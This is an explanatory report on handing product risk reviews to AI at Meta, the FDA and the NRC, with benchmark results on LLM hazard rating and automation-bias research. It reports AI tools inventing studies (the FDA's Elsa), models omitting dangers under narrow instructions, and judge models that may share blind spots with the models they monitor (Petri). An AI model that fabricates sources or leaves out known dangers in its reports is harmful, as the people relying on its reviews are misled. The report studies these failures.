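# Risks of delegating product safety assessments to AI reviewers

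## What is a product safety assessment, and how much of it has been handed to AI?

A product safety assessment, or risk review, is a check a company makes before it releases a product or feature, to find out how it could harm people and what has to change first. The harm may be physical, as with a drug or a reactor, or it may be a loss of privacy, or harm to children or the public. People used to do nearly all of this work. Since 2025, some large companies and public agencies have given parts of it to AI reviewers. These are AI systems, mostly large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text), that read documents, code or a questionnaire and do some or all of the assessment.

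AI and human reviewers both make mistakes. The particular risk of handing assessments to AI is its effect on the people still involved. Someone who receives a finished list of hazards may only check the items on it, whereas the same person starting without a list would have searched for hazards themselves.

### The steps of a risk review

Companies organise the work differently, but most versions have six steps. In an invented example, a company that runs a photo-sharing app with many teenage users wants to add a tool that suggests new contacts to them.

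The product team first describes what the feature does, whose data it uses and who sees the result. The contacts tool uses a teenager's phone book, school and existing friends to suggest twenty accounts a week that they might know, and it does this for every user between 13 and 17. The rest of the assessment depends on this description. If the team forgets to mention that the suggestions can include adults, the reviewers may never ask about adults.

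The next step is to list the hazards. Some are obvious, such as the tool suggesting an adult stranger to a 14-year-old. Others take more thought. The tool might suggest a violent parent whose number is still in the child's phone, or show a bullied pupil to a classmate she blocked, who has since opened a second account. If a man persuades three pupils in a class to accept him as a contact, he then shares three friends with everyone else in the class, so the tool ranks him highly for all of them. A purely technical check would pass that case because no code is broken. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Calli Schroeder and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argue that a reviewer has to consider a product's social setting, the people it affects and the uses its makers did not intend. In this report, scrutiny means a person's own search for hazards of this kind, as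 distinct from confirming a machine's list.

The reviewers then rate each hazard for severity and likelihood, often on a scale of one to five. Likelihood is easy to misjudge for a product with many users. Suppose the app has five million teenage users and the tool gives each of them twenty suggestions a week, or 100 million in total. If one suggestion in a million recommends a predatory adult to a child, that happens 100 times a week.

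The ratings lead to requirements. The tool must leave out adult accounts, must not reveal a child's school, and must stay off until the teenager switches it on. Someone then checks that the finished software meets these requirements, for instance by setting up test accounts and looking at what the tool suggests. Finally, a person approves the launch, sends the feature back, or stops it. A sign-off is a formal approval by a named person who is accountable for it later.

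### Four degrees of delegation

A company can hand over more or less of this:

- Prefilling: the AI drafts the forms. It writes the description of the contacts tool from the design documents and looks up the rules that apply, and people do the rest.
- First pass: the AI writes the assessment itself, including hazards, ratings and requirements, and a person then checks it.
- Triage: the AI sorts cases by estimated risk, and people examine only those it rates as risky enough.
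- Decision: the AI approves the launch or sets the conditions for it, and no reviewer looks at the case beforehand.

Real systems mix these, and the boundaries between them are less clear than the list suggests. Even prefilling can affect every later step, for example if the draft description leaves out the adult accounts. When triage marks a case as low-risk, no reviewer opens the file, so the triage result is the final decision.

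Researchers who study how people work with machines describe several kinds of human failure. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Complacency is checking a machine less than the task requires, usually because it has been reliable so far. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the AI's list leaves out the man with three friends in the class, and the reviewer never thinks of him. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. If the AI recommends matching teenagers by school to keep adults out and the reviewer agrees, the tool then reveals to strangers which school a child attends.

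### Meta before 2025, and the documents NPR obtained

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has described its use of AI in risk review at some length, and reporters have seen internal documents about it. In 2024, before the shift to AI review, Meta reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices each month before release, or nearly 17,000 a year, according to its *Privacy Progress Update*. A team of privacy experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. Teams that disagreed about a risk or its remedy had to take the dispute to product and policy leaders and ultimately to the chief executive. Meta also verified that the software did what had been agreed in the review. It was required to conduct privacy reviews after settling with the Federal Trade Commission over its handling of users' data. Meta had already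 automated some of the work by then, reusing past reviews of similar projects to speed up new ones.

At the end of May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported a much bigger change. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) cites internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the procedure set out in one slide, the product team completes a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from the AI. The decision lists the risk areas and the requirements for dealing with them, and the team itself verifies before launch that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those where the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides when it is needed.

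The people who want to launch the contacts tool also fill in the questionnaire. If they haven't thought of the man with three friends in the class, their answers contain no hint of him, and the AI has only their answers to go on. The same people then judge whether their project involves a new risk. Even features for teenagers might not go to a human reviewer. Allyn and Bond also found that Meta was considering automating reviews for youth risk, along with AI safety and "integrity", its category for such things as violent content and the spread of falsehoods.

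Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It added that it audits the automated decisions on projects that people do not assess, which means that some projects launch without a human assessment. The automation may affect European users less, because decisions about products and user data in the European Union remain with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, according to an internal announcement.

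Former employees were mostly worried about incentives. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta's own update describes privacy as "a core component" of how it evaluates its engineering teams. Both accounts of the evaluations can be true. Meta may have changed them since Krieger left, and privacy could still count for less than launch speed, which Meta also measures.

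Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She argued that people can only do so much in a given time, so a company that wants both speed and quality will need to use more AI, with humans checking it.

### Job cuts and Meta's own account

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told staff in a memo that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process" and no longer needed as many roles in some areas, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025), which draws on Business Insider. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the cuts. The memo did not include a number, but *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, from the trade blog Radical Compliance, relayed reports of more than 100.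 The blog also pointed out that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and that Meta may have had other reasons to cut jobs after hiring so fast in the early 2020s. AI's share in the layoffs is therefore a guess, but Meta has fewer people in those teams to check what the software produces.

Meta presented the new system publicly in March 2026. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti put the volume at tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. The AI prefills documents, identifies the applicable legal requirements, and scans product proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing. In most cases it does "a first pass" and experts double-check. Meta wants a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback".

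Protti claims several benefits, of which earlier detection is the most convincing. A tool that reads the design of the contacts feature in its first week could flag the question of adult accounts while the fix takes only an afternoon. A human panel that meets shortly before launch would be too late for that. Consistency is a real gain too, since two human reviewers may treat the same feature differently and nobody can keep hundreds of data protection laws in mind. But a reviewer that behaves the same way every time will also miss the same hazard every time, across all the products it reviews. Protti also says experts gain time for novel and high-impact cases. That holds only if someone recognises a case as novel, and the 2025 documents left that judgement to product teams. Protti writes that "the results are clear" but publishes no error rates and no comparison with the old process.

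Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji think the idea of delegating risk assessment to AI is misconceived. They argue that a model reproduces patterns from its training, so it will assess risks the way earlier assessments did, when a main purpose of an assessment is to find risks that earlier ones missed. They go further and call AI incapable of finding new risks, but they infer this from how models learn and report no test of Meta's system or any other. They also argue that an AI that learns from Meta's past approvals will learn Meta's past standard for what is acceptable, which they consider far too low. This argument applies even if the AI turns out to be very good at finding hazards. One of their examples of the low standard is an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

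That example also shows that human review at Meta was fallible. The company's legal, policy and engineering staff approved the chatbot policy, as did its chief ethicist. An AI reviewer has to be judged against what the old process caught in practice, which outsiders can't see.

### Where the two accounts of Meta differ

Allyn and Bond's account conflicts with Protti's on what a person does before launch. In the 2025 documents Allyn and Bond describe, the AI decides on most projects and the product team confirms its own compliance. In Protti's 2026 post, the AI writes a first draft and experts are "double checking for accuracy".

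The two accounts could both be true if Meta changed the design in the ten months between them, or if the double-checking happens on a sample after launch, which would fit the audits Meta described to NPR. Protti's post is consistent with sampling because it doesn't say that an expert opens every case. It also doesn't say how many of the tens of thousands of cases experts do open, a number that would settle most of the dispute.

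The accounts also differ on scope. Meta refers to low-risk decisions, but according to the documents, it was also considering automation for youth risk and AI safety. Both could be true, since Meta could rate many features for teenagers as low-risk, though a critic would reply that those ratings themselves need checking.

Meta has publicly confirmed that AI is at the core of its reviews, that it automates low-risk decisions, that some projects receive no human review, and that it cut risk staff. The 90% figure, the "instant decision" and the plans for youth risk come from NPR's reading of internal documents. This reporting is good evidence of what Meta intended in the spring of 2025, but it does not establish what share of reviews Meta went on to automate. Meta does use automated approval for program code, at least, through a system that Nagappan (2026) describes in *Automating Low-Risk Code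 Review at Meta*.

### AI developers

Companies that build AI models have to assess them before release, and one method uses AI models to generate test conversations and grade them. In Petri, for example, a tool that Anthropic published in October 2025, an "auditor" model plays users and simulated software tools in long exchanges with the model under test. A "judge" model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, and people read those with the most worrying scores.

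This is triage, as described above, and without it people could not read enough transcripts. When the judge and the tested model come from the same family, they may share a blind spot, meaning a hazard that both miss for the same reason, so the judge adds no protection against it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the judge's scores influence a decision to release a model, because the developer chooses what to publish.

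### The Food and Drug Administration's Elsa

Regulators review a product after its maker has assessed it. A drug company submits the evidence from its own assessment to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews it and decides whether to allow the sale. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant for its staff built on a large language model. The agency was using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols (the plans for trials on patients) and to triage inspections by identifying high-priority targets. Elsa could also summarise reports of harm to patients. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, quoted a reviewer who said a task that had taken two to three days now took six minutes.

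Staff gave mixed reports of Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025). One reviewer uploaded test reports, questioned Elsa about them, checked the answers and found "two minor mistakes". Two senior officials asked Elsa who ran the agency, and it named the previous commissioner because the underlying model's knowledge ended in April 2024.

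More serious complaints followed in July. Three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One source told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." NBC Palm Springs's *Your Health Today* (2025), drawing on CNN's material, reported that Elsa also had no access to many of the documents reviewers need. However, three of the six current and former employees CNN interviewed had found Elsa useful for tasks such as meeting notes, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*.

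The health department replied that CNN had taken its information out of context and relied on people who had never used the current version of Elsa. But the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, granted that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate", or present invented material as fact (The Decoder, *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*). So the claim that Elsa invents citations comes from a few mostly anonymous employees, and the agency admits that such a failure is possible. The reviewer's good experience doesn't contradict them, because Elsa was answering from uploaded documents, and a model is less likely to invent a source when it has been given one.

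The complaints from the summer of 2025 also concern an older version of Elsa, so they are weak evidence about Elsa today. In December 2025 the FDA offered its staff agentic AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks, for uses including pre-market reviews and the validation of reviews. The agency said more than 70% of staff used Elsa voluntarily. In May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 and merged more than 40 data systems into one platform, which it began connecting to Elsa. The underlying model has also changed from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026).

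Omissions now have more serious consequences. A reviewer who uploads files knows what Elsa has been given, but one who asks Elsa to search the agency's records sees only what it retrieves, and nothing on the screen shows that a safety report is missing. The FDA says its experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of the output. That is hard to reconcile with Makary's six minutes, since nobody can verify two days of work in that time. Athni doubts that the agency will always have enough people to do this checking, given that the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired only some of them.

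Makary and Walsh have both since left. According to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, still calls AI a top priority, but outsiders can no longer tell who is in charge of it. In November 2026 the FDA still described AI tools as part of its staff's work, using the government's new official term, "super intelligence".

### Nuclear licensing

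The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must review a long written safety case before anyone may run a commercial reactor in the United States. Both applicants and the NRC have begun to use AI in this process.

The evidence on applicants' use of AI so far comes from trials. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a tool based on GPT-4o, by then an old model, write one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Experts at Idaho National Laboratory found the chapter an acceptable first draft and expected such drafting to save about half the usual effort. The chapter gave a general description of the plant and site and an overview of the safety case, so the trial tested the tool's ability to describe a product much more than its ability to find hazards.

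A month later the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that would take a team four to six weeks. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reports that an expert who checked the document found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. Gordian converted safety analyses that human experts had already written into the form that the NRC requires. The department wants to continue in this direction, with AI making the first pass as drafter and experts refining and reviewing the drafts. It also plans a "reviewing agent", a second AI that will evaluate AI-written documents against NRC guidance before anyone submits them.

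In January 2026, the NRC's *How We Are Using AI* listed the agency's own tool, SimplifAI, as already deployed in licensing and oversight. The agency says AI is no substitute for professional judgement, but one use goes beyond clerical help. When a plant applies to raise its power output, the review covers about 120 technical areas. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* shows a prompt that instructs the AI to triage a single application by sorting its sections into three bins under the NRC's criteria for a graded review. The prompt requires an explanation for every bin, which a human reviewer can dispute. Nakanishi also describes checking new applications against the questions that NRC staff asked about old ones. That should catch familiar gaps quickly, but it is open to Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji's objection about Meta, that past reviews are a poor guide to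 a new kind of risk.

Some researchers would delegate more. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, analysed over 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 95% of the interactions between applicant and regulator involved no blocking issue. Dave proposes that AI agents act as intermediaries and resolve those exchanges, and estimates that this would cost $28 million and take 15 months, compared with roughly $500 million and seven years for an earlier application by the reactor company NuScale. The safety of this scheme would depend on how the remaining 5% are handled and whether the agents can identify them.

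Officials describe people as the last check. Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said so of a similar project in Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). But the AI tools used before that check draw on much of the same material. Gordian had access to the NRC's document archive, and SimplifAI works from curated collections of past applications and evaluations. If one AI drafts the safety case, a second reviews the draft and a third sorts the sections for the regulator, a hazard missing from the archive could get past all three before a person starts reading.

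## How well do AI reviewers find and rate hazards?

A risk reviewer must at least be able to list plausible hazards, rate them, and notice dangers that nobody asked about. In the tests published so far, large language models list hazards fairly well, but their ratings are much less reliable. Whether they mention a danger they weren't asked about depends on the model and the wording of the request.

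### Listing hazards

The test closest to an ordinary company's work dates from November 2023 and used a model that is now old, ChatGPT 3.5. For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025) asked it to assess six kinds of consumer product, including hammers, window blinds and fire extinguishers. ChatGPT listed the ways each product could fail or injure someone, scored them for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and proposed remedies. Thirteen product safety professionals then graded the results for five of the six products in 24 assessments.

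The experts rated the completeness of the hazard list good or better in 79% of the assessments, and several were surprised by how much it covered. But they rated the severity scores poor or fair in 54% of cases, and the likelihood scores poor or fair in 70%. The list for fire extinguishers named other key components but left out the pressure vessel, which is so critical that it needs regular outside inspection. Some of the remedies were absurd, such as eye protection built into a hammer.

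ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, so these percentages don't describe current models. Two features of the study's design would inflate a newer model's results as well. Collier and colleagues chose products from a database of recalls, so the main hazards were already public knowledge. The experts also judged completeness with the AI's list in front of them, which can make omissions harder to notice. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) offers a formal theory of this problem.

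The first version of ChatGPT did worse at hazard analysis as the product became more complicated. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked it 78 questions about a water heater, a relatively simple product. They found that 64% of its answers contained something useful and 59% contained something incorrect. For the simplest heater, about 11% of the words were in incorrect statements. The share rose to about 36% for a heater with extra valves and a heat exchanger.

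Fluent text can hide such errors from a manager who only skims it. In a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study, engineers go through a chemical plant section by section and ask what would happen if, say, the flow or pressure were wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four models, including GPT-4o, fill in the worksheets from a plant diagram. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid.

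Other methods are used to find accidents that arise from interactions between parts, even when each part works as intended. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues, 2025) tried two of these methods with ChatGPT and Gemini and found that neither model, working alone, reasoned about the system as a whole. Many product hazards arise from such interactions, including the one in the contacts example involving the man with three friends in the class.

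Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*. They used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable without human intervention, but they thought that with careful design it might outperform human experts. Models have improved a great deal since then, and today's would very probably write longer and better lists of hazards.

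### Rating hazards

The most detailed recent evidence on ratings comes from the car industry, which follows the international standard ISO 26262. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) describe its three scales in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*. Leaving aside the zero ratings, severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E1 (situations most drivers meet less than once a year) to E4 (situations that occur on almost every drive). Controllability runs from C1 to C3, with higher numbers meaning that the driver and others are less likely to avoid the harm.

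A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a safety level, in effect by adding them up. A total of 10 gives level D, which has the strictest development requirements. A 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, for "quality management", and requires no special safety measures under the standard.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,000 such cases from real industrial projects, with identifying details removed. In one, a car slowing down at 40 km/h near a junction produces drive force that the driver did not ask for, while a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts chose E4, S3 and C1, which add up to 8 and give level B. They chose C1 because the driver still has room to react. A model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but C3 instead of C1, which raised the total to 10 and the level to D. That mistake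 was overcautious and would mainly have cost money.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases. Each model saw three solved examples and then rated a new case, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The table below reports macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each safety level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a level combines the share of the model's ratings at that level that are correct with the share of cases belonging to that level that the model found. A model that finds 25 of 100 level-C cases and wrongly rates 25 others as level C scores 0.33 for that level. A perfect score is 1.

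| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.122 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.260 | 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.259 | 0.202 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.238 | 0.155 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.217 | 0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.208 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.178 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.164 | 0.182 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.135 | 0.113 |

The best score, 0.261, is poor. Wu and colleagues also wrote a short program with fixed rules, such as rating any case with a pedestrian or cyclist as S3. The program scored 0.171, higher than five of the eighteen results in the table.

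Written reasoning made seven of the nine models worse, and it led them to underrate hazards. Among the cases that experts had placed at levels A to C, the models together rated 14.9% as QM when they answered directly and 41.0% when they reasoned first. For level C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. In a system that sorts cases by risk, nobody would review these cases. Anyone who did would find a paragraph of reasoning for the wrong rating, which might well make that rating more persuasive.

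With written reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B more than doubled, from 24% to 53%. But a large share of the cases in the data are QM, so a model can gain accuracy by choosing QM more often while overlooking more of the serious cases. A company that tracked only the percentage of correct answers could miss this.

All 3,000 cases in the benchmark concern a single malfunction, unintended drive force, so the results may not carry over to brakes or steering, let alone to privacy. The test included no Claude model and none of the current flagships, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which may well score higher. The models received only brief instructions and three examples, and a company could give them much fuller guidance.

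The reference ratings are also expert opinion. Certified engineers produced the original ratings in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Because they could see the existing ratings, this figure probably overstates how often experts would agree if they rated the cases independently. Khastgir and colleagues add that higher safety levels are expensive, so car makers are always under pressure to choose lower ones. Some of the expert ratings may therefore be too low, and a more cautious model would be marked wrong for giving the correct rating. But this can't explain the false QM ratings, where the models were more lenient than the experts.

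A study of factory machinery gave much better results. *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) covers six models from that year, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini. When the prompt contained the safety standard's rules and the cases used the standard's wording, every model rated at least 92% of the cases correctly. When an engineer had described the cases in everyday language, several models rated only 55% to 60% correctly without the rules, and adding the rules helped considerably. With step-by-step reasoning but no rules, accuracy ranged from 40% to 99% depending on the model, even on cases that used the standard's wording.

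The two studies tested different skills. The machinery dataset already specified whether an injury was serious, how often a worker was exposed to the hazard and whether the worker could avoid it, so the models mostly had to recognise these facts and apply a rule. In SAFARI the rule is simple addition, and the hard part is judging whether a driver could brake in time. An AI reviewer is therefore likely to be more dependable when checking whether a feature keeps data longer than the law allows than when judging how easily a 14-year-old could get away from a persistent stranger.

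### Dangers outside the question

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether language models, like people, can overlook other information when they read a document for one purpose. Shin wrote 64 short radiology descriptions, each of which mentioned a lung nodule and a more dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the dangerous finding.

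Larger models varied more. On 24 of the descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the danger when it had a narrow task, although its result for the nodule work-up rests on only nine usable answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and still reached 96% when told that reporting any other finding was forbidden and would count as a failure. Shin suspects that developers differ in how heavily they weight following instructions and reporting dangers in training.

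The other models' reports omit the danger, even if, as Shin accepts, the models simply did as they were told. Shin says people fail in the same way. In an earlier study, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

The cause matters for the remedy because a company can change the question it asks. Shin gave a second model the original descriptions and GPT-4o mini's narrow reports, all of which had left out the danger, and asked it to flag any critical omission. The second model caught all 24 omissions and raised three false alarms on 24 descriptions with no hidden danger. The test was small, but it suggests that a second model can be an inexpensive safeguard.

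Risk reviews contain many narrow questions. An AI reviewer asked which privacy laws apply to the contacts tool may list them accurately but not mention the adult strangers in the design document. Short answers seem to make this worse. When Shin asked a single narrow question, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost always left out the danger, while answers to the open request averaged 1,770 characters. Forms with small answer boxes may therefore be poorly suited to finding unexpected hazards.

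Shin's descriptions were artificial, and language models graded the answers. The descriptions also stated the danger outright, so the experiment measured whether a model reports a hazard it has been told about. No design document mentions the man with three friends in the class, so a reviewer has to imagine how someone might abuse the tool to find him, which is harder.

### Human reviewers on similar work

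People miss hazards too. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Both had experienced safety engineers, worked to the same standard and put in similar hours. Halfway through, they had found 56 different hazards between them, but only 22 were on both lists. One contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation. By the end, 35 of 46 hazards were on both lists.

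The contractors agreed on the severity of 23 of those 35 shared hazards. In two cases, one team rated a hazard "negligible" and the other rated it "catastrophic". Some of the differences were justified, for example because one design used more toxic materials. Even so, one competent, careful team left out hazards that another team found.

For *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) wrote 18 answers that a supplier might give about its computer security. Fifty computing and security professionals and five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the risk of each answer from 0 to 10. The people's average was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94. All five models were more lenient on average than the people, and senior staff were stricter than juniors.

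The models did rank the answers by risk in roughly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). But the level of the ratings still matters if a company uses a cut-off, such as examining every answer rated 3 or higher. Based on the average ratings in the experiment, people would send 17 of the 18 answers for a closer look, while the models would send three. A company could set a lower cut-off for the AI, but it would first have to compare the AI's ratings with people's.

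Nobody knows which ratings were right, because the supplier was invented and no breach could follow. The professionals also disagreed a lot. The standard deviation was 2.44, so a professional one standard deviation below the human average would give about 1.2, lower than the models' average. A company with a single human reviewer could easily get one more lenient than the AI. But a second opinion often helps when people err in different directions. All five models erred in the same direction, so another model would probably have repeated the mistake.

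Pinto and colleagues gave every reviewer the relevant facts in each case and compared only their ratings, so their result doesn't show whether people or current models would find more hazards in a new product.

### Why review quality is hard to measure

A fair test of hazard-finding would need a complete and correct answer key, and for most products none exists. One reason is that severity depends on context. A suggestion to connect with a former classmate is harmless for most teenagers but dangerous for one whose family has moved away to hide from a violent parent. A test case of a few lines rarely includes such facts. Even in SAFARI, which specifies speeds and distances, the experts sometimes assumed details that the case leaves out. In one printed example, the experts describe the car as going downhill, and the model loses credit for omitting details of the road, though the printed scenario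 mentions no slope.

No one can verify before release that a list of hazards is complete. Accidents later reveal some of the omissions, but Caseley and colleagues point out that some hazards may remain unknown even after a system has gone out of service. They therefore estimate the total with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If two teams search independently, the total is roughly the number one team found times the number the other found, divided by the number both found. Halfway through the defence project, this gave 45 × 33 ÷ 22, or about 67 hazards. The teams had found 56 between them, so around 11 were probably still missing.

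The estimate's accuracy depends on how independently the teams find hazards. If both find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, their lists overlap heavily and the formula gives a low estimate of how many are left to find. Two AI reviewers with similar training could easily produce this falsely reassuring result.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a serious harm, especially when the harm is social or psychological. For *Farsight* (2024), three raters judged each of 895 possible harms from AI applications. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI systems' answers about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the answers. They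 disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, largely because they held different views of good clinical practice, so rating more carefully would not have solved the problem.

Contact suggestions for teenagers are much more like these cases than like a faulty engine. Anyone who builds a benchmark for such products must decide whose ratings count as correct. If a company uses its own past decisions as the correct answers, a high score will show only that the AI's ratings match the company's.

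## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Pilots faced this problem long before risk reviewers did. As computers took over more of the work in cockpits, psychologists tested how well people notice a computer's mistakes. People missed many of them, even when they knew the computer could be wrong and the correct reading was on the same screen. The most likely reason is that they had other things to do and little reason to check a machine that was nearly always right.

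### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested whether people become less watchful when a machine's reliability never changes. In a simple flight simulator, 24 adults did two tasks themselves, following a target with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks. A computer did the third, monitoring four gauges and correcting any that drifted out of range. If the computer missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

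Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In one group, the computer caught 14 faults in every block for half the people and 9 in every block for the rest. In the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Everyone was told beforehand that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

After four blocks, people with the changeable computer were catching more than 80% of its misses. Those with the steady computer caught far fewer, although both groups had done equally well when they watched the gauges without help. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's fault detection. The group with the steady computer improved but still did worse than the other group.

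*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people in total. When watching the gauges was their only job, people caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. They watched the gauges poorly only when they also had to follow a target and move fuel. Singh, Tiwari and Singh used a similar simulation with 120 non-pilots and also found that steady, high reliability increased complacency.

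### Following a machine against the instruments

Everyone in those experiments had the computer's help, but in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what is evidently the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and which button to press. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong or miss an event, but that the map and gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid was correct 88 times, missed six events and gave a wrong instruction six times.

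| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 noticed | 5.8 noticed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 wrong instructions followed | no instructions |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the map or gauges contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none.

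The aid still improved the total score because it helped with the 88 ordinary events. But that score gives the twelve exceptions no more weight than the rest, and in a risk review, the unusual hazards that an AI misses may be among the worst. A company that measured only the total could therefore wrongly conclude that the aid had made its reviews safer.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they relied on it anyway. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. A warning that the AI makes mistakes, which most companies already attach to their tools, is therefore unlikely to be enough to keep people checking.

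*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots, who are used to higher stakes than students in a laboratory. In a simulated modern cockpit, the pilots saw a false message that an engine was on fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut down the engine because of the message, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a real fire. Acting on the message was not necessarily foolish, since ignoring a real fire would be far worse than losing one engine.

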